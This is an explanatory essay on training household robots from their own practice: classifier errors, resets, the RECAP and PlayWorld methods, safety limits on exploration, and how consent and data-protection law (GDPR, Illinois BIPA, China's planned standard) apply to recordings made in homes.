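After each attempt, the software has to detect whether the robot succeeded and reset the scene for the next one. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) had trouble with both steps and kept switching to easier tasks. They wanted a robot to organise laundry, but this would have required too many demonstrations and starting positions, so they settled for folding a sock in half. A policy trained on 250 demonstrations succeeded about 30% of the time.

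Rules based on a sock's shape and area misjudged around 20% of the results. A classifier trained on 200 demonstrations and roughly 700 hand-labelled attempts was still wrong about 15% of the time. For instance, a sock folded twice in a Z shape is hard to spot without depth information.

When a classifier has a 15% error rate, far more than 15% of the examples it accepts can be failures. Suppose it mislabels 15% of successes and 15% of failures, and the robot makes 1,000 attempts with a 30% success rate. The classifier accepts 255 of the 300 successes and 105 of the 700 failures, so about 29% of the accepted examples show the robot failing. A policy that copies these examples will learn to fail in the same way.

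Mirchandani and colleagues moved on to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, where a check on the colour of a few pixels was almost always right. But the same policy became less successful over several hundred attempts in a day and recovered after the mitt had been left alone for some hours, probably because constant handling had bent it out of shape. About once in 100 attempts, the mitt also got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach, so they tied a string to it for the robot to pull. They eventually restricted their main physical experiments to two rigid objects, a roll of tape and a plastic nut.

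A robot that fails one reset in 100 is unlikely to work through the night without getting stuck. If each attempt takes two minutes including the reset, the robot can make 240 attempts in eight hours, and its chance of completing all of them is 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%. For a 90% chance, it could fail only about one reset in 2,300.

PlayWorld reduces such failures by using its vision-language model to detect when an object is drifting towards the edge of the robot's reach and instruct the policy to bring it back. Yin and colleagues still needed people for occasional monitoring and resets. The method can recover a carrot that has rolled away, but a person has to clean up a broken wine glass.

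### Retraining on the results

The simplest way to retrain is to add the robot's successful attempts to the human demonstrations and train it to imitate both. The new examples mostly show what the robot could already do, and repeating the process doesn't necessarily help. In Mirchandani and colleagues' experiments, one round of robot data raised success at hanging the tape from 44% to 55%, but the next round lowered it to 50%. With the nut, success rose from 47% to 57%, then fell to 46%.

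*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) also learns from failures. Its method, RECAP, from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and operators' corrections. Each attempt gets a label for success or failure. A second neural network, the value function, learns from these labels to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done, and it assigns a large penalty to situations likely to end in failure.

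Training then gives each stretch of movement a score, its advantage:

advantage = steps expected before − steps taken − steps expected after.

Suppose 100 steps seem to remain and the robot moves for 50. If 30 seem to remain afterwards, the advantage is 100 − 50 − 30 = 20, so the movement saved 20 steps. If 90 seem to remain, perhaps because the robot fumbled the glass, the advantage is 100 − 50 − 90 = −40. The policy trains on both movements, each with a text label that marks its advantage as above or below a threshold. When the robot later does the task, the software always gives the policy the "above" label, and the policy produces movements like those that had this label in training.

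RECAP gives every human correction the favourable label. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, but the supervisors in *Q-OIL* did not always do so. The method should tolerate some bad corrections, since they are only part of the data, though it cannot recognise them.

On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The robots learned from both their own attempts and operators' corrections, after pre-training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so practice alone doesn't account for the gains. Amin and colleagues found practice especially useful for improving speed and other fine details that corrections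 rarely improve.

Yin and colleagues instead use the robot's attempts to train a world model, which predicts what the cameras will show after a given movement. They then let the policy practise inside these predictions. The attempts used to train the world model don't need to be labelled as successes or failures, and the model can learn as much from a slip as from a good grasp. Success needs to be judged only when the policy practises, and a reward function trained on a few demonstrations does this.

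The table compares world models trained on different data by the visual difference between predicted and real images, where lower is better.

| Training data | Successes | Missed grasps | Slips | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Robot attempts, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Robot attempts, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.076 |

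For missed grasps and collisions, almost all of the improvement came from replacing human data with robot data, and using five times as much robot data made little further difference. For successes, the larger amount of robot data produced almost all of the improvement. Models trained on human data most often erred by predicting success when the real robot had failed, presumably because their training data contained so few failures.

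Practising inside PlayWorld's predictions raised robot policies' real-world success rates by up to 65%. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper gives two baselines for it, the policy before any practice and a policy that practised in a world model trained on human data.

A retrained policy can also be worse than the one it replaces, as happened with the tape and the nut. Amin and colleagues restart each round from the original pre-trained model to help prevent gradual drift. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) treats retrained weights as candidates that need validation before release. That validation takes further work; Mirchandani and colleagues, for example, ran 100 trials for every policy they tested on a real robot.

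### Robot-hours and person-hours

Autonomous collection uses more robot time to save some human time. In AutoRT, one person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. Whether the approach saves labour depends on how often the robots succeed and how often they need help.

The table below shows this for assumed timings. Each attempt takes two minutes, no matter who or what controls the arm. A manual reset takes four minutes of the supervisor's time, and all the robots wait while she does it. The success rates of 82% and 21% come from AutoRT, and the other figures are hypothetical.

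| Arrangement | Success rate | Manual resets | Successes per person-hour | Robot-hours per 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person drives one robot | 82% | None | 25 | 4 |
| A person watches four robots | 21% | None | 25 | 16 |
| A person watches four robots | 21% | 1 in 20 attempts | 18 | 22 |
| A person watches four robots | 50% | 1 in 20 attempts | 43 | 9 |

Without resets, a person gets about 25 successes an hour either by driving one robot (30 attempts × 0.82) or by watching four (120 attempts × 0.21), though watching takes about four times as many robot-hours. If one attempt in 20 by the watched robots needs a manual reset, the six resets add 24 minutes to each hour of watching, and driving yields more successes per hour of the person's time. If the watched robots succeeded half the time, watching would yield more, even with the resets. This comparison overstates the yield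 from driving by leaving out the scene resets that operators often have to do too, but it may also understate it, because AutoRT gave its operators harder tasks.

A robot's own success may also improve a policy less than a demonstration does. Mirchandani and colleagues compared the two in more than 10,000 trials on real robots, with over 100 hours of autonomous collection. On a tape-hanging task, a policy trained on 20 demonstrations succeeded 44% of the time. Adding 320 of the robot's own successes raised this to 46%, while adding 30 demonstrations raised it to 80%. At two minutes per attempt, the 320 successes would have taken about 730 attempts (320 ÷ 0.44), or 24 robot-hours, and the 30 demonstrations would have taken one hour.

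They conclude that a few more demonstrations beat even ten times as much robot data, but this wasn't true of every task they tried. When the task was fitting a nut onto a peg, adding 100 robot successes raised the success rate from 44% to 58%, while adding 50 demonstrations raised it to 53%. With 100 trials per policy, the five-point gap could easily be chance, but the result doesn't support the claim that demonstrations are better. Robot data also helped when it covered new conditions. Adding 50 robot successes with a different roll of tape raised the success rate on that roll from 27% to 51%.

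Mirchandani and colleagues trained each policy from scratch on a single task, and they say the results may differ for policies with large-scale pre-training. They also gained little from learning from failures, and suspect they had too little data. RECAP and PlayWorld both start from large pre-trained models and use failures successfully, so the pessimistic result may not hold for such systems. However, PlayWorld compares hours of data rather than hours of people's time, and the main comparisons for RECAP are with other training methods and earlier versions of the same model. It is therefore unclear whether practice by a pre-trained robot costs less than paying for more demonstrations.

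Human demonstrations and data the robot collects itself may work best together. Mirchandani and colleagues recorded the starting positions from which the robot had failed and asked people for demonstrations from nearby. These demonstrations helped more than the same number from random positions, but the robot's own successes from near the failed starting positions helped no more than its other successes. For the kitchen robot, this would mean practising alone to find out which glasses it drops, then having a person demonstrate with those.

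### Limits on what the robot may try

A robot that explores can record failures that demonstrations leave out, but it has to make those mistakes first. After practising in PlayWorld's predictions, a policy learned to recover by scooping up an object, which its demonstrations hadn't shown. It could learn this because a real robot had already spent 30 hours missing, dropping and knocking things. Such mistakes do little harm with carrots and towels, but a dropped glass can break and leave shards on the floor.

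A world model reduces the number of real failures, because the policy can repeat its mistakes in simulation. Some real failures are still needed, because the model's training data has to include broken glasses before it can predict that a glass will break. Developers therefore limit what the robot can do while it explores.

| Limit | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Force | AutoRT's robots pause when the force on a joint passes a threshold | Damage from a light touch |
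| Speed | AutoRT's picking program caps how far the gripper moves in each step | Harm that doesn't depend on speed, such as tipping a full cup |
| Workspace | AutoRT's robots must stay within set boundaries, and PlayWorld's arm within conservative limits | A person who walks into the area |
| Tasks | AutoRT has written rules, and staff remove unsafe objects beforehand | Unsuitable tasks that pass the filter, and objects that staff overlook |
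| Supervision | AutoRT's robots have an emergency stop and must stay in a person's line of sight unless a barrier surrounds them | Accidents too fast for a person to prevent |

Force limits protect people better than they protect glasses. The robot has to touch something before the sensors in its joints register any force, and a wine glass can tip over or crack at forces well below a threshold that still allows the arm to lift a book. To protect the glass, the developer would need to set a much lower threshold for that task, which could make the robot pause constantly.

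Every limit also removes something from the data. A robot that never moves fast doesn't learn how a full glass behaves at speed, and one that stays in the middle of the counter gets no practice near the edge. If the owner later lets it work faster or reach further, it will face conditions its training didn't cover, much like a policy that has drifted from its demonstrations. It would be sensible to relax the limits gradually and collect more data at each stage.

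Practising overnight at home would be difficult under AutoRT's rules, because nobody would be there to watch. The owner would have to shut the robot in the kitchen or find some other barrier. PlayWorld shows that a robot can run unattended overnight, but in a laboratory, where nobody comes in during the night. In a house, someone who came in for a glass of water would be within reach of a moving arm and would also end up in the training data.

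## Whose consent a robot needs for personal data

If people walk in while the robot is practising, the manufacturer may need their consent to keep recordings of them, and the owner usually can't give it for them. But the law doesn't require consent for everything a robot records, and whether it's needed depends largely on what the manufacturer does with the data afterwards.

### What the robot takes in

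A robot can collect health data without any medical sensors. ROB-IN, a publicly funded Spanish project, is developing a robot for older people who live independently at home. It would fetch things, call relatives and lead exercises, and it would also gather information about the user's daily life for clinicians or family. Liedo (2024) explains in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* that the robot would record no biometric markers. Its health data would come from the user's behaviour and routines, and could include things she hadn't noticed. The kitchen robot could collect health data by accident. If it clears away an untouched breakfast three days running, it could reasonably guess that its owner is unwell.

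The same data can serve three purposes: doing the present task, remembering the household, and training the manufacturer's models.

| Data | Present task | Remembering the household | Training the manufacturer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Finding a glass | Knowing whose glass it is | Examples of grasps, including whoever stood behind the glass |
| Voices | Following an instruction | Telling residents apart | Examples of household speech |
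| Maps | Reaching the sink | Knowing where the furniture stands | Layouts of real homes |
| Routines | Keeping clear of people at breakfast | Predicting when to clear the table | Patterns across many households |
| Health signs | Noticing a fall | Noticing that someone walks more slowly than last year | Examples for a fall detector |
| Inferences | Guessing which glass someone wants | A profile of each resident's habits | Learning to make the same guesses about strangers |

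A robot needs an image for only a fraction of a second to pick up a glass, and could then delete it. It has to store data for months to remember the household, but could keep that data inside the house. Training usually involves sending recordings out of the house and having employees or contractors look at some of them. In Xu and colleagues' laundry system, for example, a person reviews the recordings.

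An owner who tells the robot to put the glasses away accepts that it will look at them. She hasn't agreed to training, because the robot can put a glass away without sending her images to the manufacturer. Whether she has agreed to let it remember what it sees is less clear-cut. A robot that forgot the floor plan every night would be tiresome to own, but it can find the sink without a record of when she goes to bed. Agreeing to training is a bigger commitment than agreeing to memory, even if the pictures are the same, because it is much harder to remove one person's influence from a trained policy than to erase a map.

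### What the Roomba testers had agreed to

In *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet* (December 2022), Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review reported that she had obtained 15 screenshots of recordings from test homes. Gig workers in Venezuela had posted them in private social media groups two years earlier. One showed a young woman on the toilet, and another showed a boy of eight or nine lying on a hallway floor.

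The pictures came from development versions of the Roomba robot vacuum, which its manufacturer, iRobot, had given to employees and paid testers. iRobot sent the images to Scale AI, a company that hires contractors to label data. The contractors marked the objects in each picture so that later vacuums could learn to recognise them, and some contractors shared what they saw.

iRobot replied that the testers had signed written agreements acknowledging that the vacuums sent video to the company. The machines carried a bright green sticker warning of the recording, and iRobot had left it to the testers to remove anything sensitive from the rooms, including children. The company also said that the vacuums it sold to the public had different hardware and software, and that it was ending its relationship with the service provider responsible for the leak.

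No agreement allowed the workers to post the pictures, so a better consent form alone wouldn't have prevented the leak. But the process routinely involved strangers looking at the images, and iRobot told Guo that it had shared more than two million of them with Scale AI. When she followed up in January 2023, nearly a dozen testers had come forward. Some had known that the vacuum was recording but hadn't realised that other people would examine the footage, which most people would probably want to know before letting a camera into the bathroom.

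The boy was too young to sign an agreement like this, and the instruction to keep children out of view made a tester responsible for protecting him from the company's camera.

### Why the buyer can't agree for everyone

Even the buyer's consent can be weak. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) discusses "contracts of adhesion", which the customer must accept in full or reject. A parent who believes that a child needs a therapy robot may accept almost any terms. Still, the buyer had the chance to read the terms and to buy a different machine.

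The lodger had no such choice. If he objects to the robot's cameras, he can ask the owner to turn them off, but if she refuses he has to put up with them or move out. A clause in which the buyer promises to get everyone's agreement doesn't help him much. It lets the manufacturer blame the buyer if the lodger complains, but the lodger still hasn't agreed to anything.

Parents can usually consent for young children, though they may have their own interests in the recordings. Berzuk and colleagues cite evidence that children tell robots secrets they would keep from adults. If the robot stores those conversations and a parent can play them back, the parent who consented for the child may hear what the child didn't want to tell them.

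Dementia makes consent harder to rely on over time. Liedo considers someone who loses the capacity to decide no longer a suitable user of ROB-IN. But people tend to lose this capacity gradually, and they may still be able to decide about lunch when they can no longer follow an explanation of cloud storage. The robot might be the first to detect the change, from data that its user agreed to share when she understood what sharing meant. A daughter who bought the robot doesn't automatically gain authority over her mother's data. In many countries she would need legal authority to act for her mother, and she should then ask what her mother would have wanted, which may differ from what reassures the daughter.

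Visitors and care staff have the least say. A plumber may be in the house for twenty minutes, but a care worker comes every day, and the robot could log when she arrives, how long she stays and how she lifts her client, which her employer might want to know. If she can avoid the camera only by giving up the job, her agreement is hardly a free choice. Liedo focuses on the older user and recommends further research on caregivers.

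Consent normally counts because the person who gives it also lives with the consequences. The owner gets a better robot from the training data, while the plumber gets nothing and runs some of the risk. She also doesn't know how a leaked image would harm him, since he might be hiding his whereabouts from a former partner. Recordings of two people talking are also hard to divide neatly. If the owner agrees to the use of one and the lodger doesn't, her half may still reveal what he said.

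Some people don't know there is anything to refuse. Liedo cites research by Daseul Yang and colleagues, who found that people may not realise a robot is filming them unless someone warns them. Yang's team recommends that robots turn away when someone is naked or a conversation seems private. Liedo also distinguishes data protection from "intimate privacy", which means being left alone when one wants to be. A robot that stores nothing can still make someone feel watched in her own bedroom, so she should be able to send it away regardless of what she has agreed to about her data.

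### Consent and its alternatives under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, places most duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. For training data, the controller will usually be the manufacturer. If the manufacturer relies on consent, that consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

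Consent is free only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. A manufacturer would struggle to defend a robot that stops loading the dishwasher unless its owner donates her videos, because the robot can do that job without sending the videos anywhere. An imbalance of power also counts against consent, which is a problem in the care worker's case. Consent must also be specific, meaning that the person agrees to each purpose separately, so one tick for "improving your experience" can't cover both household memory and model training. For consent to be informed, people must at least know who the controller is and what it intends to do with their data.

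Consent is unambiguous only if the person takes a clear positive step. Silence and boxes ticked in advance don't count, and a plumber doesn't consent by walking past a sticker. A veto window treats silence as permission, so it can't produce consent. The owner's silence may let the robot throw out her lasagne, but it doesn't count as consent for the manufacturer to keep her video. The controller must also be able to prove that it obtained consent, and people must be able to withdraw it at any time, as easily as they gave it.

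Consent is one of six lawful grounds for using personal data. The others are a contract with the person whose data it is, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. A contract may justify using the buyer's data if the robot can't do its job without it, but not the lodger's, because the lodger isn't a party to the contract. Vital interests would cover calling an ambulance for someone who is unconscious.

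Legitimate interests are the legal ground most likely to apply to bystanders. The controller must have a real and lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights and interests of the people affected must not outweigh it, with particular care for children. A robot can surely look at the plumber to avoid running into him, but training on images of him is harder to justify. In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests in principle, but told regulators to consider, among other things, what people could reasonably expect. A plumber would expect a robot to avoid him, but would probably be surprised to find himself in a dataset for teaching robots to load dishwashers. He would have a right to object, but he could use it only if he knew about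 the dataset.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding to the GDPR an explicit provision on legitimate interests in AI development. This would make it easier for manufacturers to train on household recordings without asking for consent, although they would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people recorded.

The GDPR prohibits the use of health or biometric data unless an exception applies in addition to one of the six grounds. The exceptions include explicit consent, vital interests when the person can't consent, and health or social care by professionals bound to secrecy. A company's legitimate interest in a better product is not an exception. ROB-IN's reports to a physician might therefore not require consent under the GDPR, but using the same reports to train a commercial model would probably require it.

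The EU's Court of Justice interprets "health data" broadly. In the *Lindenapotheke* case (2024), it held that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even when no prescription is needed and the customer may be buying for someone else. By the same reasoning, a robot's log of which pillbox its owner opens is very likely health data.

Biometric data fall under the stricter rule when the purpose is to identify someone. Ordinary video of a face doesn't meet this condition unless software measures the face to recognise the person. This is a problem for a robot that greets residents by name, because it also has to measure a visiting plumber's face to check whether he is a resident. The Board's guidelines on video devices discuss a similar case, in which a hotel uses face recognition to spot VIPs who have agreed to it. The hotel also needs the consent of all its other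 guests, because the system has to scan them to find the VIPs.

When an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise that consent if the child is under 16. Member states can lower this age limit to as low as 13.

The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", so an owner who keeps the robot's map and photographs at home for her own use is probably exempt. The manufacturer isn't exempt if it processes the same photographs for its own purposes, and neither is a care agency that sends a robot to a client's home. In the *Ryneš* case (2014), the Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite. An owner whose robot records the street through the front window could lose the exemption for the same reason.

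### Illinois

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) is much narrower than the GDPR but in some ways stricter about the data it covers. Before a private company obtains a fingerprint, voiceprint, iris scan or scan of face geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and receive a written release. The Act has no general exception for legitimate interests. It excludes photographs themselves, so it probably would not have covered the Roomba screenshots unless someone had run face recognition on them.

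People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court decided that they don't need to show any harm beyond the violation itself. A 14-year-old had to give his thumbprint to collect an amusement park season pass that his mother had bought online. Neither of them had signed a release. Buying a robot wouldn't amount to consent to a scan, just as his mother's purchase of the pass didn't.

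Since a 2024 amendment, a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company using the same method. A manufacturer that negligently scanned the faces of 20 visitors in each of 1,000 Illinois homes could still owe $1,000 for each visitor, or $20 million in total.

In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued Meta after his friends uploaded pictures of him there. A federal appeals court held that the Act can protect people who aren't a company's customers, even if asking them all for consent would be impractical. The man still lost, because the numerical "face signatures" that Facebook made from the pictures couldn't be used to identify him. A robot that checks every visitor against stored faces might also avoid liability if it discards strangers' measurements immediately, though that would depend largely on what the measurements could reveal before they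 were discarded.

### China's planned standard

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a consultation on a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. News reports differ on whether the ministry had published draft rules. Eastern Eye (2026) refers to "draft standards", and 聯合新聞網's *怕人類愛上機器人？*, a Taiwanese report based on CNN's report, also describes a draft.

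*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, says the ministry was inviting comments from 3 to 9 December on a "project plan" for a standard it intended to write. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) says officials wanted views on whether to start the work, and that the drafters would have 18 months. If they use all of that time, the text won't be ready until about the middle of 2028.

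Under the plan, as Global Times (2026) summarises it, the standard would require manufacturers to get people's informed consent, build in safeguards that switch on automatically in "private settings", encrypt any biometric data they store, and delete data within set time limits. China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) already requires consent unless another legal ground applies, and generally requires separate consent for sensitive data such as biometrics. The automatic safeguards would be a bigger change because they could protect the plumber and the lodger without anyone having to ask for their consent.

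How much the safeguards protect people will depend on definitions that don't exist yet. If "private settings" means bathrooms and bedrooms, a household robot might switch off its cameras before entering them, but if it means the whole home, the robot would have to work under the safeguards all the time. It is also unclear from the summaries whether visitors must consent or only the user. Some of the companies that will help settle these questions have a stake in the answers. N1 lists UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot among the main drafters, and Unitree is a partner in the HIW500 dataset, which was recorded in real homes.

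The plan would also have users confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand. This confirmation, which Eastern Eye calls consent, is permission for the contact. It wouldn't settle whether the manufacturer could keep a recording.

### Whether information is enough

All these rules assume that people who have the relevant facts can make up their own minds. Berzuk and colleagues doubt this for social robots, which use faces, voices and gestures to make interaction easier. They write mainly about consent to the interaction itself, from a Canadian legal perspective, but most of their argument also applies to data.

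Berzuk and colleagues point out that consent requires understanding as well as disclosure. A patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ has received information but hasn't understood it. Social robots make understanding difficult because people respond to them as if they were alive. Even infants follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's, and adults attribute feelings to a stick that moves in certain ways. They accept that people know a robot is a machine, but argue that this knowledge doesn't reliably determine how people react when the robot is in front of them.

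A robot's appearance can also mislead people about what it records. Someone might undress in front of a robot that has closed its eyes while a camera elsewhere on its body is still running. The philosopher John Danaher regards such concealed abilities as the worst form of robot deception, since they lead people to let their guard down. He is less worried about a robot that appears to see but can't, because people would probably be too cautious around it.

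Finally, people may trust a robot both as a computer, which they assume to be objective, and as a companion, which they don't want to disappoint. Berzuk and colleagues conclude that if a user agrees because of this pressure, the decision isn't really the user's, and no amount of information makes it consent.

Their evidence is stronger for the claim that robots influence people than for this conclusion. A robot that adapted its script to people's cultural background got them to help it for nearly 30% longer. In another experiment, almost half the participants carried on with a tedious task because a robot urged them to, although they knew they could stop. Neither experiment involved a decision about data. A closer example is Boxie, a small robot that obtained a great deal of personal information, apparently because people found it adorable. Berzuk and colleagues also cite a 2000 study in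 which they say a "social robot" got people to disclose intimate details by first sharing its own, but the study's title refers to computers. If an ordinary computer can do this, the problem isn't unique to robots.

The argument could also apply to charming salespeople, who influence decisions too, yet the law doesn't treat every purchase from one as void. Berzuk and colleagues would answer that a salesperson can be charmed in return, and can't measure a customer's expression with a high-speed camera while searching her social media. Their legal comparison with bars seems more useful. Canadian courts expect a business that profits from selling alcohol to take some care of drunk customers, because alcohol weakens their judgement. By analogy, a company that profits from a robot's charm should have duties towards its users that a signature doesn't remove. These duties would protect users even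 if most of their consent were valid.

Their main example is a small humanoid robot called NAO, which other researchers had tested with an autistic child in a session of about 15 minutes. The child made more eye contact with it than with his teacher. A parent can read NAO's terms, but the child is the one who may become attached to it without understanding that it could pass on what he tells it. Berzuk and colleagues think informed consent may be only a legal fiction in such a case, which seems right for secrets the child tells the robot.

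Consent may still be worth having when it is incomplete. Berzuk and colleagues cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill's *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) on the difficulty of understanding what one agrees to. O'Neill also argues there that fully specific consent is an illusion in medicine too. She thinks the purpose of asking is to protect people against deception and coercion, so procedures should let them control how much information they receive and withdraw consent. Layered consent helps people control the information by giving the essential facts first and the details behind them. Continuing consent gives them chances to withdraw by asking again as things change. Medical researchers have developed continuing consent into "dynamic consent", which Jane Kaye and colleagues described in a 2015 paper of that name. Participants use an online interface to see how researchers are using their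 samples and data, and can change their choices over the years.

This approach would have helped the Roomba testers. Some of them had missed that contractors outside the company would look at the pictures, and they would have learned this if it had been in the first layer. A second request before the images went to Scale AI would have given the testers another chance to refuse. The approach also suits a learning robot, because its owner can't know on the first day what it will be able to infer about her after a year.

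It does less to address influence. People who have lived with a robot for a year may be fonder of it than they were on the first day, so they could find its requests harder to refuse. One precaution would be to ask them by other means, such as a letter or an app, preferably when the robot isn't in the room. Berzuk and colleagues themselves propose narrowing the gap between what a robot appears to do and what it does, and avoiding designs that interfere with the choice to use it. They don't claim that either would remove the problem, since some pretence is part of what makes a robot social.

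Continuing consent also depends on an ongoing relationship. The owner can revise her choices every month, but the plumber will have left before the second layer. He would be better off if the robot blurred his face before saving anything, or didn't save the recording at all.

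## How a robot can ask for consent and keep to the answer

A robot that relies on consent has to ask for it, and its software has to apply the answer whenever a camera or microphone is on. Asking early interrupts people less, but they know less about what they are agreeing to.

### How often to ask

The least demanding design is to ask for consent once, at purchase. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a customer who pre-orders NEO, the company's home humanoid, states by doing so that she has read the privacy policy and consents to it. Reading the policy takes a few minutes, but she can place the order without reading it. She can back out before the robot is in her house, and the company gets a record of her agreement.

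Consent given once goes out of date, though. Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan (2016), in *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices*, imagine a seven-year-old who practises reading with a robot for three years. His parents want only help with his reading, but the manufacturer keeps his records, and a larger company buys the manufacturer. When he is 30, the new owner uses what it knows about his early speech to market products for his baby.

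A robot can instead ask before each session, such as an hour in which a remote employee will drive it. With three sessions a week, the owner answers 156 questions a year, but she keeps strangers out between sessions and can put away her letters and warn the lodger before each one. However, her consent covers the whole session, even if someone she wasn't expecting arrives partway through.

Asking about each type of data separately gives her finer control. If the robot distinguishes six kinds of data, from images to inferences, and three purposes, from the present task to training the manufacturer's models, she has 18 choices. Asking about all of them before every session would mean 2,808 questions a year, so a developer would normally have the robot store her answers and ask again only about something new.

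Asking for consent by data type is imperfect because the types overlap. An owner who shares her routines but not her health data can still reveal something about her health, such as that she left her breakfast untouched three days in a row. Some files are also hard to divide. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, which covers the company's four-legged robot, describes service logs that combine raw sensor data with the robot's interpretation of that data. The customer decides when to send a log, but a rule such as "share maps but not images" would be hard to apply to it.

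In the most demanding design, the robot asks for consent at the moment of capture. Someone who walks into view ten times a day would be asked 3,650 times a year, often enough to stop thinking about the answers. Still, this is the only one of the four designs that includes the plumber, because he is there when the robot asks, though he is unlikely to give the question much thought while dealing with a leak. The robot must also sense something before it can ask about it, so if it interrupts an argument to request permission to record, both people learn that it was listening.

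### An experiment on being asked

Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, tested whether people care more about being asked or being told. They showed 200 adults, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, four two-minute videos of a coaching session. A robot, shown as an animated figure on a screen, passed on to a human coach what it had worked out from the client's activity tracker. It had detected some exercise and, from her heart rate and a calendar entry reading "date night", a probable intimate encounter. (The client could equally have been a man, since viewers watched over the client's shoulder and imagined themselves in that place.)

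The videos varied whether the robot explained beforehand what it had inferred, whether it asked before sharing, and whether it spoke up without a prompt from the coach. When the robot asked, the client could answer "all", "no" or pick items by number. Viewers rated how much they trusted the robot and how appropriately it treated private information, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| Explained its inferences | Asked before sharing | Spoke unprompted | Privacy rating | Trust rating |
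|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

Viewers' privacy ratings averaged 1.6 points higher, and their trust ratings 0.6 points higher, when the robot asked. Explaining without asking achieved very little, since the privacy ratings in the first two rows don't differ significantly. All the viewers knew that the client had already agreed to let the robot use the tracker, so they evidently didn't consider that general consent enough.

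Nilgar and colleagues tested four of the eight possible combinations of their three two-setting factors. They acknowledge that this prevents them from separating the effects of explaining and speaking unprompted. An unusual interaction between those two factors could also, in principle, explain the result for asking, since the robot asked in exactly those videos where both were present or both were absent. That seems unlikely, because viewers also ranked the robot's request for confirmation as the strongest influence on their ratings.

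A more serious limit is that the client in the script always answers "all", so viewers saw a robot ask and then share everything, but never saw one accept a refusal. The experiment therefore shows that people like being asked, at least in videos, but it doesn't show that asking protected anyone.

Of the 200 viewers, 100 wanted the robot to ask both before and during a session, 99 wanted it to ask only beforehand, in private, and one wanted it to ask only during the session. Most wanted to discuss the matter aloud. Nilgar and colleagues cite work on voice assistants by William Seymour and others, who warn that a badly designed spoken request can undermine informed consent. Seymour's group recommends interrupting people rarely and giving them a real chance to refuse. A private question before the session, listing the items, would be enough for about half of this sample.

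### What NEO's owners can control

NEO's owner must approve each remote session. The robot is meant to do simple chores alone, but for harder ones the owner can book a 1X employee in the United States, who controls it with a virtual-reality headset. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, the owner schedules a session and then lets the operator in by voice or phone. The rings on the robot's ears change colour while the operator is connected, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025), but a visitor would need to know what the colour means.

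1X also promises to blur people in the operator's view and lets owners mark no-go zones. SMARTmania points out drawbacks to both. Blurring people leaves the letters on the table in view, and a robot kept out of the bathroom can't clean it. Blurring also doesn't affect sound, and BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that operators can hear through the robot as well as see. The owner can also drive NEO herself from anywhere in the world, so a system that relies on her approval won't protect the lodger if she uses the robot to look in on him.

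The sessions also produce training data. In Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says that taking over remotely after the robot fails provides very high-quality data for retraining it. Kelly and colleagues collected the same kind of corrections from their drivers, but 1X's come from customers' homes.

Reports conflict on whether owners can keep their data out of training. Ynetnews' *NEO* states that early buyers will have to agree to a "contract" that lets employees see inside their homes, officially to collect training data. The word may come from Børnich's interview with The Wall Street Journal, where he spoke of a "social contract" and said 1X couldn't improve the product without customers' data. But TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's FAQ, which tells customers who don't want to help improve NEO that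 "you can always opt out". SMARTmania also reports that the robot works without data sharing and that owners can forbid the use of their data for improvement at any time.

As of January 2026, the *Privacy Policy* (2025) that 1X's customers accept covered the company's website, with sections on cookies, payments and job applicants, but not what the robot records or how 1X trains on those recordings. The pre-order terms they accept include nothing about training or remote operators. These terms refer to separate terms of sale, which buyers see only when they buy. A customer can cancel for a full refund until 14 days after 1X invites her to order, so she should have time to read the terms of sale before she risks her deposit.

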